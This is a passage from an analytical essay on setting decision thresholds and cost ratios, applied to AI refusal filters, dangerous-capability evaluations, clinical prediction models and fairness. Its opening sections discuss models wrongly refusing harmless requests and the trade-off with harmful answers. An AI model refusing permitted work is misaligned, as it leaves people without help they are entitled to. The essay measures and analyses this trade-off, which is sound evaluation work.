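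Anthropic gives no margin of error or number of prompts for the 0% wrong-refusal rate, so readers can't apply the 3/n bound directly. The margins on the harmful-answer rate, 0.73 points for Fable 5.1 and 0.16 for Opus 5, allow a rough guess at the sample size. If these are ordinary 95% intervals on independent answers, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on about 3,600 answers and Opus 5 on more than 50,000. Zero wrong refusals in 3,600 harmless requests would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.08%, about the same as Opus 5's 0.09%.

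A single rate also gives all harmful answers the same weight. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 mostly because of questions about illegal drugs, where it often refused the request and then gave practical detail meant to make drug use safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly and counts many of them as harmful even though they discouraged use. Each of these adds as much to the rate as an answer that helps someone plan an attack. The comparison would be more useful with a separate rate for each policy area, weighted by how serious the harm is.

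Newer models have moved along the trade-off in both directions. In June 2026 Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often, before the company applied additional safeguards. Whether either change was an improvement depends on the base rate and the costs, which neither summary gives.

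Anthropic considers how harmful a miss would be when it sets its filters. For Fable 5.1, it accepted a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, and therefore more false alarms than with Opus 5, because the new model is more capable. This is consistent with the threshold rule, since a stronger model makes a missed request more harmful, which lowers c.

### When a test cannot rule out a danger

Before release, Anthropic also tests whether a model has dangerous abilities. Here the event is that the model has the ability, and the action is to apply stronger safeguards. A false alarm hampers legitimate researchers, while missing a real ability could contribute to a catastrophe. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses *CB-1* if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon, and *CB-2* if it can replace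 the scarce experts needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the company's mark of 0.80, but did poorly on a third test, which Anthropic no longer considers very meaningful. The company treats both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as having the ability and applies the matching safeguards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes an earlier case, in which the company could not rule out that the model had reached a risk level and released it with the safeguards for that level. These decisions match the threshold rule with a small c. If a false reassurance is 1,000 times as bad as needless safeguards, a 0.1% probability that the model has the ability is enough to justify the safeguards, and the probability after a doubtful test result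 is far higher than that.

Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. The evidence is mostly human judgement from small groups. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it as useless. In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, also notes that the finding depends heavily on human-intensive tests.

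In an automated test of designing genetic sequences, each model made eight attempts, and Anthropic compared the average score with those of human participants. A model that could do something dangerous one time in ten would fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. If a person could try repeatedly and recognise a success, the best attempt would also matter more than the average. One of Mythos 5.1's attempts at predicting how sequences behave beat the best human participant.

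Anthropic gave both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 expanded biological safeguards although it judged that neither crosses the CB-2 threshold. This makes sense if the chance that the judgement is wrong is small but above c for those safeguards. Cheaper safeguards have a lower c, so a developer can reasonably add them one at a time as doubt grows, well before concluding that a model has crossed the threshold.

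Anthropic handled doubt differently in a test of the ability to run covert influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range that the company associates with a higher risk tier. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because scores appeared to have reached the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons to distrust the score, but the company still has to choose safeguards, and that choice depends on how likely the model is to have the ability, given everything else known about it. Repeating the test would not help, since a model slightly above the threshold and one far above it could both reach the ceiling.

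## Who should set the costs

When Anthropic decides how readily its filters block requests, it also decides how many wrong refusals one stopped attack is worth. An evaluator who scores those filters with a cost ratio makes the same kind of decision. The alternative is to publish the probabilities and error rates and let other people supply the costs. Philosophers of science debated that alternative in the 1950s, and most of their arguments apply to AI evaluation.

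### Can an expert leave the costs to others?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that it is probable enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but we would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

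Rudner expected critics to reply that scientists should report the probability and let society decide whether it is high enough. He answered that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires a judgement about the evidence.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests on a sample of polio vaccine make it fairly probable that the whole batch is free of active virus. That may be good enough for inoculating a pet monkey but not a child. A single decision to accept or reject the batch will therefore be wrong for either the doctor or the vet. If the scientist applies the strictest standard, the vet loses vaccine that was fit for monkeys. If the scientist instead gives both of them the same probability,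 each can apply their own costs. In the threshold rule, the scientist supplies p and the user supplies c.

Jeffrey admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that books on electrodynamics don't assign a probability to Maxwell's equations. He replied to Rudner that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious to his view, and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal.

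Rudner's objection arises in practice because someone has to decide whether a model's probabilities are accurate enough before it is released. In the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, even the true probabilities had an average ECE of 0.033 on 1,000 people, so evaluators have to tolerate some error. How much they can tolerate depends on the use. An error of three percentage points rarely matters to a surgeon with a threshold of 40%, but it could ruin a screening programme with a threshold of 1.5%. An evaluator can partly avoid the judgement by publishing the calibration plot with its uncertainty instead of a verdict.

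Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that value judgements enter earlier, before there is any probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists dosed rats with dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote. Classing borderline slides as harmless makes dioxin look safer, which spares industry some regulation and may harm the public. Classing them as cancer has the opposite effect. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would help if errors were then spread evenly across all groups, but the higher doses had left visible damage in the slides, and most of the borderline cases were in the higher-dose groups.

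The melanoma clinic could have the same problem. Suppose 20 of the 285 harmless moles in its 5% group were borderline, and a stricter pathologist called them melanomas. The group would then have 35 melanomas among 300 patients, and a model calibrated to those labels would report 12% instead of 5%. With a threshold of 10%, the doctor would refer all 300. Each model is calibrated to its own labels, but the doctor sees only a percentage and can't tell how strict the pathologist was. Evaluators can at least publish results under both labellings. In the ChatGPT Health example, relabelling one disputed asthma case cut the total cost by 70%.

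Philosophers still disagree about how widely the argument from inductive risk applies. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) defended it in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* against Brian MacGillivray, who rejects it for risk assessment. They hold that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

### Probabilities or a cost-weighted score

A developer who publishes calibrated probabilities follows Jeffrey's view. An evaluator who averages expected cost over a chosen range of cost ratios is closer to Rudner's, because someone had to judge which ratios were plausible. A decision curve falls between the two, since the researcher picks the range and readers find their own threshold within it.

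Jeffrey's division of labour works only if the user sees the probability and can act on it. When a chatbot advises someone to see a doctor within 48 hours, or a filter blocks a message, the output is a decision with the costs already built in. The developer has to set c in these cases, even if nobody writes it down.

Developers also have to choose which model to release. The clinic's original model and its rival are both calibrated but suit doctors with different costs, so releasing only one favours some users. Choosing by an overall score such as the Brier score doesn't avoid this, because the score weights the cost ratios in its own way. If the developer trains a model for net benefit at one threshold, as Gorgels and colleagues tried, the training itself builds in assumptions about costs.

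The division also works less well for public decisions. The doctor and the vet can each make their own decision, but a government sets one dioxin limit for both factory owners and the people who live near the factories. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by appealing to this difference between private and public decisions.

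Leaving costs out of an evaluation therefore makes sense when it reports probabilities to people who will apply their own costs. It makes much less sense when the evaluation is meant to choose the best model or approve a product, because metrics such as accuracy and F1 then imply cost ratios that nobody chose.

### Getting a threshold out of people

The usual method is to ask how many interventions someone would accept to find one true case, as with the urologist who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer. The threshold depends on whether that number counts all interventions or only unnecessary ones, since ten biopsies per cancer includes nine unnecessary ones. This makes little difference at low thresholds but a large one at high thresholds. Someone who accepts two operations per cancer has a threshold of 50%, while someone who accepts two *unnecessary* operations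 per cancer has a threshold of 33%.

Vickers and colleagues describe another approach, which starts with risks of 1% and 99%, where the decision is obvious, and moves inwards from both until the doctor is no longer sure what to do.

Evidence about the treatment can replace part of the questioning. In another of their examples, a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking at a heart attack risk of 10% or more, because at 10% it lowers the risk by one percentage point, which matches the risk of the side effect. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. Doctors and patients then only need to say how bad the side effect is compared with a heart attack. If someone considers it half as bad, their threshold is half as high.

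*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends settling the threshold with clinical experts and patient focus groups before the analysis. Many researchers take it from existing practice instead. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) does this for diabetes prevention and lung cancer screening. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) takes two thresholds for statins from clinical guidelines. For each threshold, the last column of the table gives the implied harm of a miss relative to a false alarm.

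| Decision | Threshold | Where it came from | A miss is this many times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for lung cancer | 1.5% | UK and US screening programmes | 66 |
| Tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer | 1.66% to 3% | three guidelines | 59 to 32 |
| Statins | 7.5% or 20% | guideline risk categories | 12 or 4 |
| Lifestyle programme against diabetes | 15% | a risk score in clinical use | 5.7 |
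| Advanced surgery for an ovarian tumour | 5% to 40% | discussions with clinicians | 19 to 1.5 |

A scan is much milder than an operation, so the thresholds should differ between rows. The 13-fold spread in ratios within the last row is harder to explain, because those clinicians were all considering the same decision. Van Calster and colleagues note that the right weights can vary with the patient, the health system and even the clinician. According to *Early-Stage Ovarian Malignancy Score versus Risk of Malignancy Indices*, the choice in practice depends largely on each physician's discretion, so two women with the same risk and the same wishes may get different operations.

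Thresholds from existing practice can also mislead. A small budget can force a screening programme to set a higher threshold, and anyone who infers c from that threshold counts the budget limit as part of the harm of a scan. The risk estimates used with a threshold may also be wrong. Pfohl and colleagues cite evidence that the risk equations in the statin guidelines overestimate risk for some people and underestimate it for others. If a tool's estimates were double everyone's true risk, doctors who treated at an estimated risk of 7.5% would be treating at a true risk of 3.75%, and the implied ratio would be 26 instead of 12.

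Researchers can't determine the threshold from the test data. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016) point out in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* that a decision curve needs only predicted risks and outcomes, which contain no information about how much harm an unnecessary biopsy does.

### Costs that one ratio leaves out

The costs of acting on a prediction can differ between groups of people. Older patients, for example, may be more likely to die in surgery, which raises the cost of a false alarm for them. Reading the whole population's decision curve at each group's threshold can mislead, as Kerr and colleagues show with two models that look almost equally good in the whole population. In their example, the threshold is 40% for group 1 and 60% for group 2.

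| Net benefit | Model I | Model II |
|---|---|---|
| At 40%, whole population | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| At 40%, group 1 only | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| At 60%, whole population | 0.140 | 0.134 |
| At 60%, group 2 only | 0.140 | 0.191 |

Model I is much better for group 1 and model II for group 2, but the curves for the whole population don't show this. Those curves are right for a group only if the event is as common there as elsewhere and the model's predictions have the same spread. Groups with different costs seldom meet both conditions. Age, for instance, affects both the risk of cancer and the risk of surgery.

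Groups with different costs need separate decision curves, which assumes that people within a group share the same costs and that each group is large enough to test on. Adding the groups' net benefits together also assumes that a correct alarm is worth the same in each group. Kerr and colleagues conclude that decision curves aren't useful if every patient has a personal threshold. Such patients can still compare a calibrated probability with their own threshold, as Jeffrey proposed.

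When people may stop answering alarms, the simplest adjustment is to subtract a fixed amount for each alarm. Suppose answering any alarm, true or false, takes staff time worth a fraction d of one correct alarm. Acting on a case with probability p then gains (p − c)/(1 − c) − d, so the threshold rises from c to c + d(1 − c). If answering 20 alarms is as bad as missing one melanoma, d is 0.05 and the clinic's threshold rises from 10% to 14.5%. Vickers and colleagues make a deduction for obtaining the prediction, but it can't replace this one because it doesn't depend on the number of alarms.

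A fixed charge assumes that the hundredth alarm gets as much attention as the first. Roulston and Smith's compliance rate, the probability that people act on a warning, drops this assumption. At the clinic's 10% threshold, the net benefit per 1,000 patients is 21 for referring everyone at 20% or above and 12 for referring only the 65% group. If doctors followed 90% of the stricter policy's alarms, most of which are right, but only half of the looser policy's, most of which are wrong, the net benefits would be 11.0 and 10.6, so the stricter policy would be slightly better. This calculation assumes doctors ignore alarms at random. If they mostly ignored the false ones, the looser policy would lose less net benefit. The calculation also treats the compliance rates as known, but a hospital can learn them only by watching people use the system.

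When there are too few places, as at the clinic with only 50 biopsy appointments, the cutoff is raised. This assumes that the clinic can predict how many high-risk patients will come. One more appointment would reduce the expected cost by 0.1, as much as sparing someone a needless biopsy, and the clinic can use this figure to judge whether extra capacity is worth its price.

A patient's own threshold for treatment leaves out harm to other people. Suppose a patient thinks an untreated infection is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary course of antibiotics, which gives a threshold of 5%. Every course, needed or not, also encourages resistant bacteria. If that harms other people as much as a needless course harms the patient, the total harm from a needless course rises from 1 to 2, and the net benefit of a needed one falls from 19 to 18. The threshold doubles to 2/(2 + 18), or 10%.

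When a safety filter wrongly refuses a request, it bothers the user and may lose the developer a customer. The victim of a harmful answer is often someone else. A refusal threshold that reflects only the interests of users and developers will therefore be too high. Including the victims' losses assumes that harms to different people can be measured on one scale, and someone has to represent the victims. In Douglas's dioxin example, too much regulation similarly hurts industry and too little harms public health, so asking either side for its threshold wouldn't settle where to set it.

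### Fairness between groups

*Equalised odds*, a common fairness standard, requires a model to have the same sensitivity and the same false alarm rate in every group. It conflicts with the threshold rule when risk is distributed differently across groups. Suppose a calibrated model gives everyone in two groups of 1,000 people a risk of either 5% or 20%, with 200 people at 20% in the lower-risk group and 600 in the higher-risk group. Doctors with a threshold of 10% treat everyone at 20%. In the lower-risk group, they treat 50% of the people who would have the event and 17% of those who wouldn't. In the higher-risk group, the rates are 86% and 56%. To equalise these rates, they would have to treat some people at 5% or leave some at 20% untreated, and either would raise the expected cost.

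Pfohl and colleagues tested how much this matters on US insurance records. Their models predicted the ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke and fatal heart disease, to guide statin prescribing. They compared one ordinary model for the whole population with separate models for each group, models trained to do well for the worst-off group, and models penalised for performing unequally across groups. Once the thresholds were corrected for miscalibration, no alternative gave any group more net benefit than the ordinary model. A few did better before the correction because they happened to be better calibrated.

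Pfohl and colleagues found that strong penalties for unequal error rates brought the rates together, but also made predictions cluster around the average risk and reduced net benefit for every group. Correcting the thresholds recovered most of the lost net benefit but brought back the differences in error rates. The researchers recommend developing a model that is calibrated and predicts well for every group, then setting the threshold based on the benefits and harms of treatment.

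This advice assumes that the costs are the same in every group, that there are enough places, and that the records are equally accurate for everyone. If doctors miss more heart attacks in one group, a model calibrated to their records will underestimate that group's risk, and checking it against the same records won't reveal the error. A model may also need group membership as an input to be calibrated for each group. *Designing equitable algorithms* reports that leaving race and ethnicity out of a diabetes model would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it.

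Ordinary net benefit has another gap. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero in every group, although a group with more disease is worse off without treatment. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore use

subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × net benefit,

where λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents, 0.58 for their diabetes programme. A group scores 1 if the disease doesn't burden it at all. In data on 477,558 people from UK Biobank, a large health study, the score per 10,000 people with no programme was 9,801 for white people and 9,380 for Asian people. A model that included ethnicity raised these to 9,808 and 9,435. A model without it gave Asian people less than half as much of a gain. Choosing 5% of people at random for the programme also narrowed the gap, but only by making both groups worse off.

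When places are unlimited, each group can have the model that suits it best, but limits force a choice between groups. At the 1.5% threshold for lung scans, the models selected about 4.8% of people. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then capped scans at 3% and varied the threshold for the most deprived fifth of the population. Among the best available policies, that group's score varied by 4.2 per 10,000 and the overall score by only 0.8. Favouring the worst-off lowered the overall score only slightly here, but the cost ratio can't be used to decide whether to do it, because it compares two kinds of error rather than the interests of different people.

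### Weights that suit the product

Someone who has already seen the results can often choose a range of costs that favours their own model. For cost ratios from 5% to 20%, the clinic's original model has an average cost of 27.3 per 1,000 patients and its rival 24.3. For ratios from 20% to 50%, the averages are 26.5 for the original and 30.1 for the rival. Someone promoting either model could describe the range that favours it as clinically relevant.

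Researchers sometimes let a model's results set the costs without meaning to. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* defines "reasonable" thresholds as those between the two points where a model's curve crosses the default lines. By that definition, every model is useful over its whole reasonable range. *A nomogram for predicting viral encephalitis based on cerebrospinal fluid biomarkers* reports a benefit at thresholds from about 15% to 70%. A 70% threshold implies that missing a brain infection is less than half as bad as an unnecessary work-up, which few doctors would accept.

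Fixing the range in advance helps and is simple to do, as in the cytology study that preset a range of 0.05 to 0.30. It is a weaker safeguard when a company sets the range for a public test, because the company may already know from private tests where its model does well. A regulator or guideline body could set one range for all competing products.

Publishing error counts leaves the evaluator less room for choice. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%. Software by Kerr and colleagues plots similar counts. In their simulated example, 746 of 1,000 men would be sent for a prostate biopsy at a 20% threshold, and 328 of them have cancer. Readers can weigh the 418 unnecessary biopsies however they like. For a chatbot that gives one of four levels of advice,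 the equivalent is a table showing how often it gave each level of advice for cases at each true level. Such tables still depend on who was in the test and who labelled the cases, so both should be reported with them.

Rudner thought objectivity meant being precise about the value judgements in an inquiry. A developer who wants to advertise a single result could meet that standard by stating the break-even ratios. For example, the developer could say that the rival model is the better choice if a missed melanoma is between 3 and 24 times as bad as a needless biopsy.
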